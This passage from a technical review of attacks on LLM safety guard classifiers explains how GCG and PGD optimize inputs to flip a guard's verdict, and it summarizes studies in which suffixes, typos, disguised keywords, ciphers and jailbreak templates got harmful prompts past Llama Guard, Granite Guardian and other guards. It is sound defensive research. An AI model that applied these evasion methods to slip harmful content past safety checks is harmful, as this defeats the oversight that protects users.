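A guard may pass a prompt that a person can recognize as harmful but the generator cannot interpret. The guard has made an error, and if someone used its verdict to search for the prompt, the direct attack succeeded, even though the attacker got no harmful answer. A developer comparing guards should count the error. A company measuring harm from its current service should not, but it should keep a record of the prompt because a more capable generator might be able to interpret it.

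A service can fail even when its guard labels every question correctly. A user can split a harmful project into questions that are harmless on their own, then assemble a harmful answer from the replies. A guard that sees one question at a time can judge each correctly, and the user doesn't need to optimize the text. If the guard receives the whole conversation and the harmful purpose is apparent from it, a "safe" verdict on that conversation is an error.

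A guard can also fail to give a verdict. Young found that two guards sometimes answered the prompt instead, as a chatbot would. Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6% of its outputs and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. Young identified these cases with an automated check for long, conversational outputs and confirmed only a sample by hand.

When a guard produces harmful text instead of a verdict, the effect depends on how the deployment's software handles the missing verdict, since that software normally reads the guard's output without displaying it. Young considers this failure worse than an ordinary false negative because the guard itself produces harmful text, which would be true if the text reached the user.

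How software handles outputs with no readable verdict makes a large difference for Granite Guardian 3.2 5B. Young reports that the guard correctly flagged 49.9% of the harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%. The remaining 38% or so apparently produced no verdict that Young's software could read. Software that blocks these unclear outputs would let through 12.5% of the harmful prompts, while software that treats them as safe would let through about 50%. Blocking them would also stop harmless prompts whenever the guard failed to give a verdict. For guards that answer in a single token, reading the probabilities of the verdict tokens instead of searching the printed output would avoid the problem.

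## How optimization finds an input the guard misreads

A direct attack needs a number to minimize, such as the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" logit, which shifts a little with almost every edit even when the verdict stays the same. An attacker can make tiny changes to an image by following the gradient, but text can change only by whole tokens, so the search has to pick promising swaps and test them.

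### The attacker's objective

Let x be a harmful text and s a string that the attacker adds to it. Write z_unsafe(x, s) and z_safe(x, s) for the logits of the two verdict tokens when the guard processes x and s together. The attacker looks for the s that minimizes

g(x, s) = z_unsafe(x, s) − z_safe(x, s)

and leaves x as it is. The guard's score falls whenever g falls, and at a threshold of 0.5 the text passes once g is below zero. An attacker who does not know the threshold can keep going past zero to gain a margin.

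Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, used this objective against the HarmBench classifier, an open model that researchers use to decide whether a jailbreak has worked. The formula is the same, with "Yes" and "No" as the verdict tokens. Meta's test of its image-and-text guard, described in *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024), maximized the probability of "safe" instead. The two objectives can differ because a language model spreads probability over its whole vocabulary. The gap can fall while a third token becomes the most probable, so that the guard outputs no verdict. The difference is negligible for a guard that gives nearly all its probability to the two verdict tokens.

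Attacking some guards requires a more complicated objective. Against ShieldGemma, a single string has to lower the gap for every type of harm that would otherwise trigger a block. A guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict has no single gap to minimize, because the reasoning can vary between runs. An attacker could average over several runs, but testing each string would then take much more compute.

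An attacker can also look for one string that works on many texts by minimizing the sum of their gaps. Such a string is harder to find but needs no further optimization for each new text. Maximizing g instead causes false alarms. Chi and colleagues did not test this because they did not consider false alarms a useful goal for an attacker.

### What a gradient shows

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. It then computes the verdict logits from these numbers, layer by layer. The gradient of g shows how fast the gap would change if any one of the numbers rose slightly. If the gradient for one number is 2, lowering that number by 0.01 lowers the gap by about 0.02.

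For a small change δ to the embedding e, the estimate is

g(e + δ) ≈ g(e) + ∇g · δ

where the last term multiplies each small change by its gradient and adds up the results. Backpropagation, the procedure that developers use to train these models, computes the whole gradient in a single backward pass. Without it, an attacker would have to change each number separately and run the guard again every time.

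The estimate describes the slope at the current input, so it becomes unreliable as the change gets larger. This matters much more for text than for images.

### Images and projected gradient descent

A pixel can become slightly darker or lighter without altering what a picture shows. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses this freedom. The attacker sets a budget, such as the most that any color value may change, and takes repeated small steps within it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the rule for maximizing a classifier's error. Written for lowering the gap, it is

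p_new = Π(p − α · sign(∇g))

Here p is the image as a list of color values and α is the step size. The sign function replaces each gradient with +1 or −1, so every value moves by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the gap. The projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value.

Suppose a color value starts at 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the budget allows a change of up to 8. If its gradient stays positive and each step is 3, the value goes to 97 and then 94. The next step would take it to 91, which is outside the budget, so the projection sets it to 92.

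Changes this small can matter because an image contains so many values. Llama Guard 3 Vision rescales each image and splits it into four pieces of 560 by 560 pixels, which makes about 3.8 million color values. Suppose that changing one value by one level moves the gap by an average of one ten-millionth of a logit. Changing every value by 8 levels in whichever direction lowers the score would then move the gap by about 3, enough to take a score from 0.82 to 0.18. This calculation assumes a constant slope, but the slope changes in a real model, so PGD recalculates the gradient after each step.

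The right perturbation budget depends on whether the attacker needs the image to keep its meaning. Chi and colleagues used small budgets to represent an attacker who does, and large ones for an attacker who adds an image only to fool the guard. Even their smallest budget made the guard miss harmful prompts far more often.

Mądry and colleagues also tested whether PGD tends to get stuck at poor solutions. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, using classifiers for handwritten digits and small photographs. The runs ended at different altered images but with almost the same error. They conjecture from this that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better than PGD. If that also holds for image guards, one that withstands a thorough PGD test would probably withstand other gradient attacks within the same budget. But their evidence comes from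 much smaller models and images.

### Why text needs a different search

Each token in a vocabulary is a separate point in embedding space, so if an attacker moves a token's embedding slightly in the direction of the gradient, the result usually matches no token and nobody can type it into a chat window. Anyone running an open guard can feed it such an embedding directly, which is useful for studying the model but does not produce text that works on someone else's service.

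One solution is to optimize the embeddings as if they were pixels and then convert the result to real tokens. The conversion can undo the gain, because the nearest real token may be far from the optimized point. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared its method with two earlier ones that relax the choice of tokens in this way. Neither earlier method made a chat model produce the exact target text.

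Trying every possible string is also impractical. With a hypothetical vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and five added positions, there are 10²⁵ possible strings. Even changing just one of the five tokens gives about 500,000 options, each requiring a separate run of the guard.

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the method that Zou and colleagues introduced, uses the gradient to shorten this list and then tests real tokens. Against a guard, one round works as follows:

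1. Run the guard on the text with the current added string, and compute the gradient of the gap.
2. At each position in the string, use the gradient to estimate how every token in the vocabulary would change the gap, and shortlist the most promising.
3. Draw a random sample of swaps from the shortlists. Each swap changes one token.
4. Run the guard on each resulting text and record the actual gap.
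5. Keep the swap with the lowest gap and start the next round from there.

For the second step, GCG represents the token at a position as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The current token's entry is 1 and all the others are 0. The gradient for this list gives each token a number, and the estimated effect of replacing token a with token b is

estimated change in g = (gradient for b) − (gradient for a)

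Since *a* is the same for all candidates at a position, the search can rank them by the gradient for *b* alone. *White-to-Black* used the same kind of estimate to choose character swaps.

The fifth step makes the search greedy because it takes the best option in the sample without planning ahead. The version by Zou and colleagues accepts the best swap even if it raises the gap, which may help the search escape a dead end. A variant in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) keeps the current string when no candidate improves on it.

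Each round takes one backward pass for the gradient plus the forward passes to test the sample. Zou and colleagues found that the tests take by far the most computation. They also found that choosing swaps from all positions worked much better than an older method, AutoPrompt, with the same number of tests. AutoPrompt picks one position at the start of each round and tests replacements only there.

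### A worked example with four tokens

Consider an invented guard that measures three features of a text and combines them with fixed weights:

g = 2f₁ + f₂ − f₃

The features f₁ and f₂ indicate harm, and f₃ indicates a harmless context. Each token adds to or subtracts from the features, but no feature can fall below zero. The harmful text has feature values of 1, 2 and 1, so its gap is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 and the guard labels it unsafe.

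The attacker may add one token and starts with A, which changes nothing. The gradient here is 2 for f₁, 1 for f₂ and −1 for f₃. The table compares the gradient's estimates for three possible swaps with the guard's actual results.

| Token | Change to f₁, f₂, f₃ | Estimated change in gap | Actual features | Actual gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0 | – | 1, 2, 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| B | −4, 0, 0 | −8 | 0, 2, 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
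| C | −1, −1, +1 | −4 | 0, 1, 2 | −1 | 0.27 |
| D | 0, +1, +2 | −1 | 1, 3, 3 | 2 | 0.88 |

The gradient ranks B first, with an estimated change of −8. But f₁ can fall only from 1 to 0, so B lowers the gap by 2. C lowers it by 4, as estimated, because it changes all three features without pushing any past the limit. GCG tests the candidates and keeps C. At a threshold of 0.5, this changes the verdict to safe. At a threshold of 0.2, the gap must be below about −1.39, so the search would have to continue, for example by adding a second token.

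The last stage of this guard is linear, and without the limit at zero, the gradient would exactly predict the effect of substituting any token. A real guard has many nonlinear steps between the tokens and the verdict, and replacing a token usually changes the input enough that the gradient only approximates the effect.

Even a search that tested only B would lose just one round. With B in place, f₁ is at its limit, so its gradient is zero. New estimates rank C first and correctly predict a change of −2.

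### How good the gradient's ranking is

In practice, the ranking by gradient can be poor. *Faster-GCG* (2024) compared it with the ranking by actual result in 640 samples from attacks on language models. The concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, was only 0.044. It rose to 0.285 when the gradient ranking also penalized tokens whose embeddings were far from the current token's, which is consistent with the estimate failing mainly for large changes.

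*ADAPT* (2026) found something similar when using GCG to search for texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a language model. The top-ranked tokens produced more than their share of improvements, but most of the other improvements were spread almost evenly over the ranks. GCG's gradient estimate also favored certain common tokens and undervalued others that would have helped.

GCG can still succeed because it chooses which swap to keep by measuring each sampled swap's actual effect. If many swaps lower the gap, a sample from a mediocre shortlist will usually contain one. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) relies on this by replacing the computed gradient with a predicted one, which does not need to be exact. A defense that only made a guard's gradients less accurate would therefore probably slow GCG down without stopping it.

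None of these measurements used a guard's verdict as the objective, so the gradient could be a better or worse guide for that objective. The weak ranking also makes a failed attack ambiguous, since it may be that no short string can change the text's verdict or that the search missed one. Gao therefore treats the share of verdicts that a short GCG search changed as a lower bound.

### Searching with scores or verdicts alone

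An attacker with black-box access has to search without gradients, which Mądry and colleagues call a "zero order" attack. If the classifier returns a score, the attacker can keep each change that lowers it, much as GCG does in its last two steps, but has no gradients to shortlist which changes to try.

An attacker who has the classifier's weights needs less computation to find which words matter. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, describes two common methods. An attacker with the weights can use the size of the gradient at each token, which takes one backward pass for the whole text. An attacker without them can replace or alter each token in turn and measure the change in the classifier's output. For a 200-token text, this takes about 200 queries, and the attacker must still search for a better wording afterward. *Black-box Generation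 of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018) used this two-stage approach, first finding the important words and then altering them slightly.

For images, the difference is much larger. Estimating the gradient by changing one color value at a time would take about 3.8 million queries for an image at the size Llama Guard 3 Vision processes, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step, so practical black-box attacks have to use a rougher estimate.

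A verdict without a score gives the attacker even less information. Suppose that evading a guard takes three separate changes to a text, and that a random attempt at each has a 1 in 100 chance of being right. If the score drops with every correct change, the attacker can find the changes one at a time, in about 300 queries on average. If the guard returns only "safe" or "unsafe", the verdict stays the same until all three changes are right, so random attempts would take about 100 × 100 × 100, or one million, queries.

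These invented numbers exaggerate the contrast, since real changes are rarely so independent and an attacker would not choose them blindly. But they show why hiding or rounding scores makes an attack harder. Microsoft's severity levels reveal more than a bare verdict but less than a precise score, because many small improvements leave the level unchanged.

A hosted service can also charge for queries, limit their rate and record them. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) reports that a search using only scores could evade OpenAI's moderation endpoint. The paper measures the effort in requests because the endpoint was free but rate-limited. An attacker running an open guard on a private machine has none of these restrictions.

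A white-box attack may also do better for reasons other than gradients. Gao also tried a search that combined ready-made harmless framings, guided by the HarmBench classifier's score, and found it far less effective than GCG. But GCG could use any token, while this search was limited to a fixed set of phrases, so the comparison does not show how a score-based search would do with the same freedom.

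### The original target was a chat model's opening phrase

Zou and colleagues designed GCG to make chat models answer harmful requests. They looked for a suffix that would make the model begin by agreeing and repeating the request, because a model that started this way usually went on to answer. They targeted only the opening because a request can have many acceptable answers and the attacker may not know any of them.

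If the opening phrase has H tokens, y₁ to y_H, the quantity to minimize is

L = −log p(y₁, …, y_H | prompt) = −[log p(y₁) + … + log p(y_H)]

where each probability is calculated with the preceding tokens already in place. If ten tokens each have a probability of 0.8, the whole phrase has a probability of only about 0.11.

Zou and colleagues considered targeting only the first word of the response, such as "sure". But a suffix could produce that word by changing the subject, for example with an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke, and the model would then be agreeing to tell the joke. Including the request in the target phrase reduced this risk.

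For most guards, the first token is the complete verdict, so the attacker can optimize directly for the desired result. With a chat model, the attacker optimizes for an opening phrase meant to lead to a harmful answer, but the model can agree and then refuse, or answer without using the phrase. GCG drew harmful behavior from the chat model Vicuna in 99 of 100 cases in one test, and an exact target text in 88 of 100 cases in another.

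### Whether a two-way verdict is easier to move

A guard's verdict depends on which of two tokens is more probable, so the attacker only has to reverse that ranking. This plausibly takes less optimization than making a model produce a phrase, but the evidence is indirect.

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, used GCG against 13 guards and two general-purpose configurations of Mistral. Adding at most four tokens changed most verdicts on each of them. Bassani and Sanchez note that GCG's creators used 20 tokens against chat models. That length was chosen in advance and was not the shortest that worked, so the difference does not establish that guards are five times as easy to fool. A fair comparison would run the same search at each string length against a guard and a chat model built on the same base model.

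*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) offers a possible explanation for why optimization can find an input the guard misreads. Fort measured how much of a language model's output an attacker can dictate by controlling part of its input. The amount of output the attacker could dictate grew in proportion to the amount of input they controlled. Controlling one bit of output took about 16 to 25 bits of input, over a wide range of model sizes. Fort mostly changed the models' internal activations directly, but found a similar ratio when changing tokens.

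A choice between "safe" and "unsafe" carries at most one bit of information. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 provides about 16.6 bits. By Fort's ratio, one or two tokens should therefore be enough to determine the guard's verdict, which is close to what Bassani and Sanchez found.

The same calculation fails for GCG's original target, though. If the input and output use the same vocabulary, forcing ten arbitrary tokens should take about 160 to 250 tokens of input, far more than the 20 that worked on chat models. The likely reason is that GCG's target is an opening phrase that repeats the request. The model already gives that phrase some probability, so an attacker needs less control to produce it than to produce arbitrary tokens. The difficulty of changing a verdict must likewise depend on how strongly the guard already favors "unsafe", which a count of bits leaves out. Applying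 Fort's ratio to guards is therefore conjecture, and its agreement with the results for short strings may be a coincidence.

Some verdicts also appear hard to change. How hard depends on the text and on which part of it the attacker controls. In Gao's test, the texts still flagged after the search scored at least 0.93, so they were not close to passing. Chi and colleagues found that an attacker who could change only the prompt had much less success when Llama Guard 3 Vision was judging the response.

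### What the added string does inside the guard

Researchers have also looked inside guards to see how an added string changes the verdict. Some altered the guard's internal computation to test what causes the change, while others only compared its internal values with and without an attack.

The most direct test is *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*, which examined GCG attacks on four classifiers from the BERT family. These language models are usually much smaller than guards such as Llama Guard, and they produce a label without generating text. The paper used activation patching, which copies internal values from a model's run on one text into its run on another. If values from an attacked text change the verdict on a clean one, those values help cause the error.

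The researchers traced the effect to particular neurons in the early layers, which the added tokens activated. The attention mechanism, which lets a model use information from one position when processing another, then carried the signal to the rest of the text. Separate attacks used the same small set of neurons. The researchers worked out what these neurons responded to and used this to write readable texts that fooled the classifiers. Some of these texts also fooled NemoGuard, a family of guards about ten times as large.

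This supports the idea that the classifiers had learned shortcuts, meaning features that usually go with harmless text but do not make it harmless. GCG found strings that activate those features. The success on NemoGuard suggests that larger guards share some of the shortcuts, but the patching experiments covered only the BERT models.

*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) also intervened in the computation, using toxicity classifiers. It identified a set of attention heads that were vulnerable to attack. Switching them off improved accuracy on attacked texts and preserved it on ordinary ones, so at least part of the classifiers' weakness came from heads they didn't need to classify ordinary texts accurately.

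*Gamma-Guard* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides observational evidence on Llama Guard itself, comparing original texts with versions altered by several kinds of attack. The embeddings of the two versions already differed at the start, but the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" calculated from the values at each layer looked the same through layer 27 and separated only in the last five layers. Attention was also more spread out in the attacked texts, with less of it on the important words.

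Lv and colleagues conclude that the weakness begins in the embeddings and grows as the signal passes through the model. Their measurements are consistent with this but do not prove it. Any change to a text changes its embeddings, even when the verdict stays the same. The attack may also have had an effect before layer 28, even though the probabilities there are similar, because a method for reading verdicts from the final layer may miss a signal that earlier layers represent differently. Diffuse attention could be a cause of the wrong verdict or just another effect of the added tokens. Activation patching on Llama Guard could help separate these possibilities.

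## How guard models fared against text attacks on their own weights

Most of the evidence on how well open guards withstand direct text attacks comes from one study. Bassani and Sanchez, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), ran GCG against 15 models and also tested them with typos, disguised words, ciphers and ready-made jailbreaks.

Thirteen of the models are guards: four each from Meta and IBM, two each from Google and Nvidia, and MD-Judge, an academic guard built on Mistral 7B. The other two entries are both Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose chat model, under two different sets of instructions. Bassani and Sanchez included it because they had earlier found it about as accurate as the leading guards when told to moderate.

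Each model classified 100 harmful prompts from SimpleSafetyTests, a public set designed to reveal critical safety failures. The prompts are plainly unsafe, so a competent guard should catch nearly all of them. In most tests, each model also classified 100 safe prompts altered in the same way as the harmful ones. This control helps distinguish guards that recognize harm in an altered prompt from guards that flag anything unusual.

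### Results with one, two and four added tokens

For the direct attack, the researchers used GCG to find suffixes of one, two or four tokens. The table gives the false negative rate on the harmful prompts.

| Model | No attack | 1 token | 2 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
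| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| Llama Guard | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Llama Guard Defensive (Nvidia) | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Llama Guard Permissive (Nvidia) | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| MD-Judge | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
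| Mistral, own instructions | 0.13 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral, MD-Judge's instructions | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

Llama Guard 3 8B, the most downloaded guard at the time, missed one of the 100 harmful prompts without an attack. Adding one token raised that to 54, and adding four raised it to 100. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B missed only 13 prompts with one added token, but 98 with four. Nvidia's Defensive guard did best against four tokens and still missed 81.

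With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, running the guard 100,000 times would test every possible one-token suffix for a prompt. GCG tests only some of them, so the share of prompts for which one added token could flip the guard's verdict may be higher than the table shows. Testing every four-token suffix is impossible, but those rates are already near their maximum.

The attacks changed the guards' verdicts, but Bassani and Sanchez did not pass the attacked prompts to a generator to see whether it would give harmful answers. They think a search could plausibly find a suffix that defeats both a guard and the chat model behind it, but they did not try to find one.

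### What the headline average includes

Bassani and Sanchez state in their abstract that a single adversarial token can deceive the models 44.5% of the time on average. This figure is the mean of the one-token column, and it includes prompts the models already missed without an attack. The no-attack column averages about 7%, so the token raised the average by about 37 percentage points.

Another way to measure the effect is to count only the prompts that a model caught without the attack. The table implies that the 15 models together gave 1,393 correct verdicts without an attack and 832 with one added token. The token therefore changed about 40% of the correct verdicts, assuming it never caused a model to catch a prompt it had missed. Leaving out the two Mistral entries changes little, since the 13 guards alone average 43% with one token.

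The starting rate makes more difference when comparing individual guards. With one token, ShieldGemma 9B missed 61 prompts and Llama Guard 3 8B missed 54, but ShieldGemma had already missed 28 without it. The token changed 33 of ShieldGemma's 72 correct verdicts (46%) and 53 of Llama Guard's 99 (54%). The total number of misses is more useful to a company choosing a guard, while the number of changed verdicts is more useful for studying the attack.

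The starting rates are also low because the prompts are obviously harmful. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 1% of them, but in Young's tests it caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts, many of which were disguised. An attacker might not need a suffix for disguised prompts.

Bassani and Sanchez treat poor results as evidence of weakness but don't treat good results as evidence of strength, because a guard that does well on blatant requests may still fail on subtler ones. All the prompts were in English, and no model had more than about 10 billion parameters. Each set had only 100 prompts, so differences of a few points between guards mean little.

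### Size, version and instructions

Larger guards were not generally harder to fool. In three of the study's four pairs of guards that differ in size but belong to the same version, the larger guard missed more prompts, whether one or two tokens were added. The exception is Granite Guardian 3, where the 8B model did better than the 2B model.

Newer versions were not consistently better. One token made the original Llama Guard miss 42 prompts, Llama Guard 2 miss 97 and Llama Guard 3 8B miss 54. Granite Guardian improved between versions 3 and 3.1, from 32 misses to 13 for the 8B model and from 41 to 8 for the 2B model, but the improvement largely disappeared with four tokens.

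The two Mistral entries differ only in their instructions. With one added token, the model missed 89 prompts under one set of instructions and 15 under the set written for MD-Judge. MD-Judge, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, missed 78. A model fine-tuned for moderation is therefore not necessarily harder to attack than a general-purpose model with suitable instructions.

The Mistral result matters for companies that run a guard with their own policy, because rewriting the policy changes the text around every prompt and could make the guard easier or harder to fool. A published attack rate applies to the instructions used in the test. The better instructions helped much less at four tokens, where Mistral still missed 86 prompts.

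Choosing Nvidia's Defensive guard over its Permissive one involves the same trade-off as lowering a threshold. The Defensive version missed fewer attacked prompts at every suffix length, but it also flagged 52% of safe prompts placed inside jailbreak templates, compared with 18% for the Permissive version.

### Typos and disguised words

Bassani and Sanchez also altered prompts without using gradients. In one test, software picked out the keywords in each prompt and put one random typo in each, such as a missing letter or two swapped letters. In another, they disguised the keywords in six ways, including removing the vowels, putting spaces between the letters and replacing letters with similar-looking characters. Most chat models can still understand text altered in these ways.

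Llama Guard 3 8B missed 6% to 13% of the harmful prompts with typos, depending on the type of typo. An attacker who can see the verdict can try all five types and use whichever works, which raised the miss rate to 20%. With the best of the six disguises for each prompt, the model missed 32% according to the study's table, or 30% according to its text.

The best typo for each prompt gave an average false negative rate of 31% across all 15 models, and the best disguise gave 42%. On average, the disguises did almost as well as one token optimized with GCG, and they did better on seven models. With two tokens, GCG beat the best disguise on every model.

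An attacker who sees only the guard's verdicts can test all six disguises on a prompt with six queries, and will often succeed. If all six fail, that attacker has to come up with another disguise. An attacker with the weights can add more tokens and keep searching, and four tokens were enough to get almost every harmful prompt past the guard.

Indirect wording also worked fairly well at getting harmful prompts past the guards. The researchers reworded the prompts with euphemism, metaphor or ambiguous language, and did so by hand because automatic methods often changed the meaning. The models missed 30% of these prompts on average, and Llama Guard 3 8B missed 32%. Correcting the spelling before the guard reads a prompt could undo some of the typos, as Bassani and Sanchez point out, but it would not help against euphemisms.

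### Why the safe prompts matter

None of the Granite Guardian models missed more than 7% of harmful prompts altered with typos or disguised keywords, even with the most effective alteration for each prompt. Results on safe prompts show that some of this apparent robustness comes from flagging altered text whether or not it is harmful. In each pair of numbers below, the first is the share of harmful prompts missed and the second is the share of safe prompts flagged.

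| Change | Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | Llama Guard 3 8B | ShieldGemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% / 1% | 1% / 0% | 28% / 0% |
| Typos that replace a letter | 1% / 27% | 13% / 2% | 43% / 0% |
| Spaces between letters | 1% / 0% | 3% / 0% | 27% / 0% |
| Vowels removed | 0% / 49% | 22% / 2% | 55% / 0% |
| Look-alike characters | 0% / 92% | 10% / 21% | 41% / 3% |
| Morse code | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

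On prompts written with look-alike characters, Granite Guardian 3.1 8B flagged every harmful prompt but also 92 of the 100 safe ones, so its verdicts were almost useless for telling the two apart. Llama Guard 3 8B missed ten harmful prompts but separated the two groups much better. Granite Guardian made almost no errors of either kind on prompts with spaces between letters, so it had not simply learned to reject all unusual text.

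False alarms on look-alike characters may matter little, since people with harmless questions have little reason to write that way. False alarms on typos matter more, because a service that blocks the flagged prompts would interrupt many users who type carelessly or write in a second language. Replacing a single letter in each keyword made Granite Guardian 3.1 8B flag 27% of the safe prompts and Granite Guardian 3 2B flag 62%.

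The cipher results show even more clearly why these tests need safe prompts as a control. Nvidia's Defensive guard caught every harmful prompt in Morse code, but it also flagged every safe one. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B labeled every prompt in both sets safe, so neither guard could have been using the meaning of the text. When an attacker could choose the best of three ciphers for each prompt, 12 of the 15 models missed all the harmful prompts. Bassani and Sanchez suggest that the guards had seen few ciphers during fine-tuning, because most of their training sets derive from a collection of ordinary conversations.

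The evaluation did not add GCG suffixes to the safe prompts, so it is unclear why Granite Guardian 3.1 was relatively resistant to a single token. The guard may have detected the harmful request despite the token, or it may have flagged the prompt because of the odd token itself. The second explanation is a reasonable guess, given how the guard responded to typos.

### Jailbreak templates and memorized attacks

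A jailbreak template is a ready-made text into which a user can insert any request. Bassani and Sanchez inserted their test prompts into 84 templates from a public collection. Most guards caught most of the resulting prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 10% on average, and Llama Guard 3 1B missed 5%.

An attacker needs only one template that works. When the researchers counted a prompt as missed if any of the 84 templates got it past the guard, both guards missed all 100 prompts. This can happen even if the average miss rate across templates is low. If four templates worked on every prompt and the other 80 never worked, the average would be about 5%, but an attacker who tried all 84 would always succeed.

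The Granite Guardian models, MD-Judge and Nvidia's Defensive guard did much better, missing at most 8% of the prompts under the same rule. But they flagged many safe prompts placed in the templates. MD-Judge flagged 89%, and the four Granite Guardian models flagged between 22% and 85%. These guards may have learned to recognize the templates themselves, though some templates contain wording that a person might also consider harmful.

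A guard that blocks known templates regardless of content may still be useful, since few people paste a harmless question into a jailbreak. The bigger concern is whether it would recognize a new jailbreak. The researchers tested this with a published jailbreak that hides a request inside layers of fiction. It had almost no effect on the Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma models, so they reworded it but kept the same logic.

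The rewritten version was far more effective. With the best variant chosen for each prompt, Granite Guardian 3.1 8B missed 52% of the harmful prompts, up from 2%, and ShieldGemma 9B missed 80%, up from 33%. Bassani and Sanchez conclude that these guards may have been trained on the original or something similar. The new wording may also be a better jailbreak, because it raised the miss rate of several other guards too. Either way, resistance to the published text did not carry over to a close variant. Jailbreaks that hide the request in computer code also got past most of the guards.

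### Training on suffixes did not protect Granite Guardian

Granite Guardian is the only guard in the study whose makers report training it on GCG suffixes. It still missed 93% to 100% of the harmful prompts with four added tokens, probably because of how IBM made the training data.

Padhi and colleagues searched for suffixes that would make a chat model comply, whereas the suffixes in the JRC study were meant to make the guard answer "no" when asked whether a text is harmful. These goals can require quite different tokens. Even if IBM had searched against the guard itself, further training would have changed its weights, and an attacker could have run a new search on the finished model.

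The training may still have helped with shorter suffixes, since the two Granite Guardian 3.1 models have the lowest miss rates at one token. But Padhi and colleagues describe the earlier Granite Guardian 3 models, which missed 41% and 32%. Nvidia's two guards missed 15% and 26%, and Bassani and Sanchez list no adversarial training for them. So the training data alone does not explain the ranking. A fair test would compare two copies of the same guard, one trained with the suffixes and one without.

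IBM also labeled the adversarial prompts for a separate "jailbreaking" risk. Granite Guardian checks for one risk at a time, and a service can run it once for general harm and again for jailbreaking. A suffix would then have to change both verdicts. The JRC study gives only one miss rate per model, so it does not show how much a second check would help.

### A second test on Llama Guard

Lv and colleagues attacked Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 8B with GCG and 11 other methods. They tested each attack on 100 examples from each of three public benchmarks. The table gives the accuracy of the unmodified guards under GCG.

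| Benchmark | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 28% | 18% |
| XSTest | 18% | 12% |
| AdvBench | 6% | 25% |

GCG therefore changed between 72% and 94% of the verdicts. This supports the JRC finding that both guards are highly vulnerable, but not its ranking of them. In the JRC study, Llama Guard 2 was much easier to fool with a single token than Llama Guard 3 8B. Under GCG, Llama Guard 2 did worse on AdvBench but slightly better on the other two benchmarks. Which guard is more robust seems to depend on the texts and the limits of the search.

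Both guards scored 100% on the original texts of all three benchmarks, which is unlikely for a random sample of text labeled by people. The evaluation probably included only texts that the guards had already classified correctly, or used the guards' own verdicts as labels. If so, the accuracy figures in the table show the share of verdicts that the attack did not change, not how accurate the guards would be on attacked traffic.

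XSTest also contains harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. When a guard model flags one of these as unsafe, the error is a false alarm rather than an evasion.

Attacks that replaced words or rewrote whole sentences were even more effective than GCG on BeaverTails, where neither guard's accuracy exceeded 6% under any of them. On AdvBench, the attacks that replaced words were not more effective than GCG against Llama Guard 3 8B, which kept an accuracy of 21% to 35%. Replacing a word, unlike adding a suffix, can remove the harmful part of a text, so some of the changed verdicts may have been correct.

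An attacker with the weights can also try to make the guard flag safe content as unsafe. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) reports that an optimized attack of this kind succeeded more often on Llama Guard 3 than on the original Llama Guard.

### WildGuard

The JRC study does not include WildGuard, and the GCG prompts in the CourtGuard test targeted chat models, so neither shows how well WildGuard would withstand prompts optimized against its own weights.

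The closest available evidence is from Kang and colleagues, who added suffixes to harmful texts and refined the suffixes with two automated methods, PAIR and AutoDAN. In PAIR, one language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on another model's responses. Each suffix began as a claim that the risk categories had changed, an unrelated reasoning task, or a direct instruction to the guard. Kang and colleagues used only texts that all five guards in the comparison had flagged before the attack.

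| Guard | Flagged texts that passed after the attack |
|---|---|
| WildGuard | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o acting as a guard | 64.5% |
| Aegis Defensive (Nvidia) | 67.7% |
| MD-Judge 2 | 77.6% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 92.8% |

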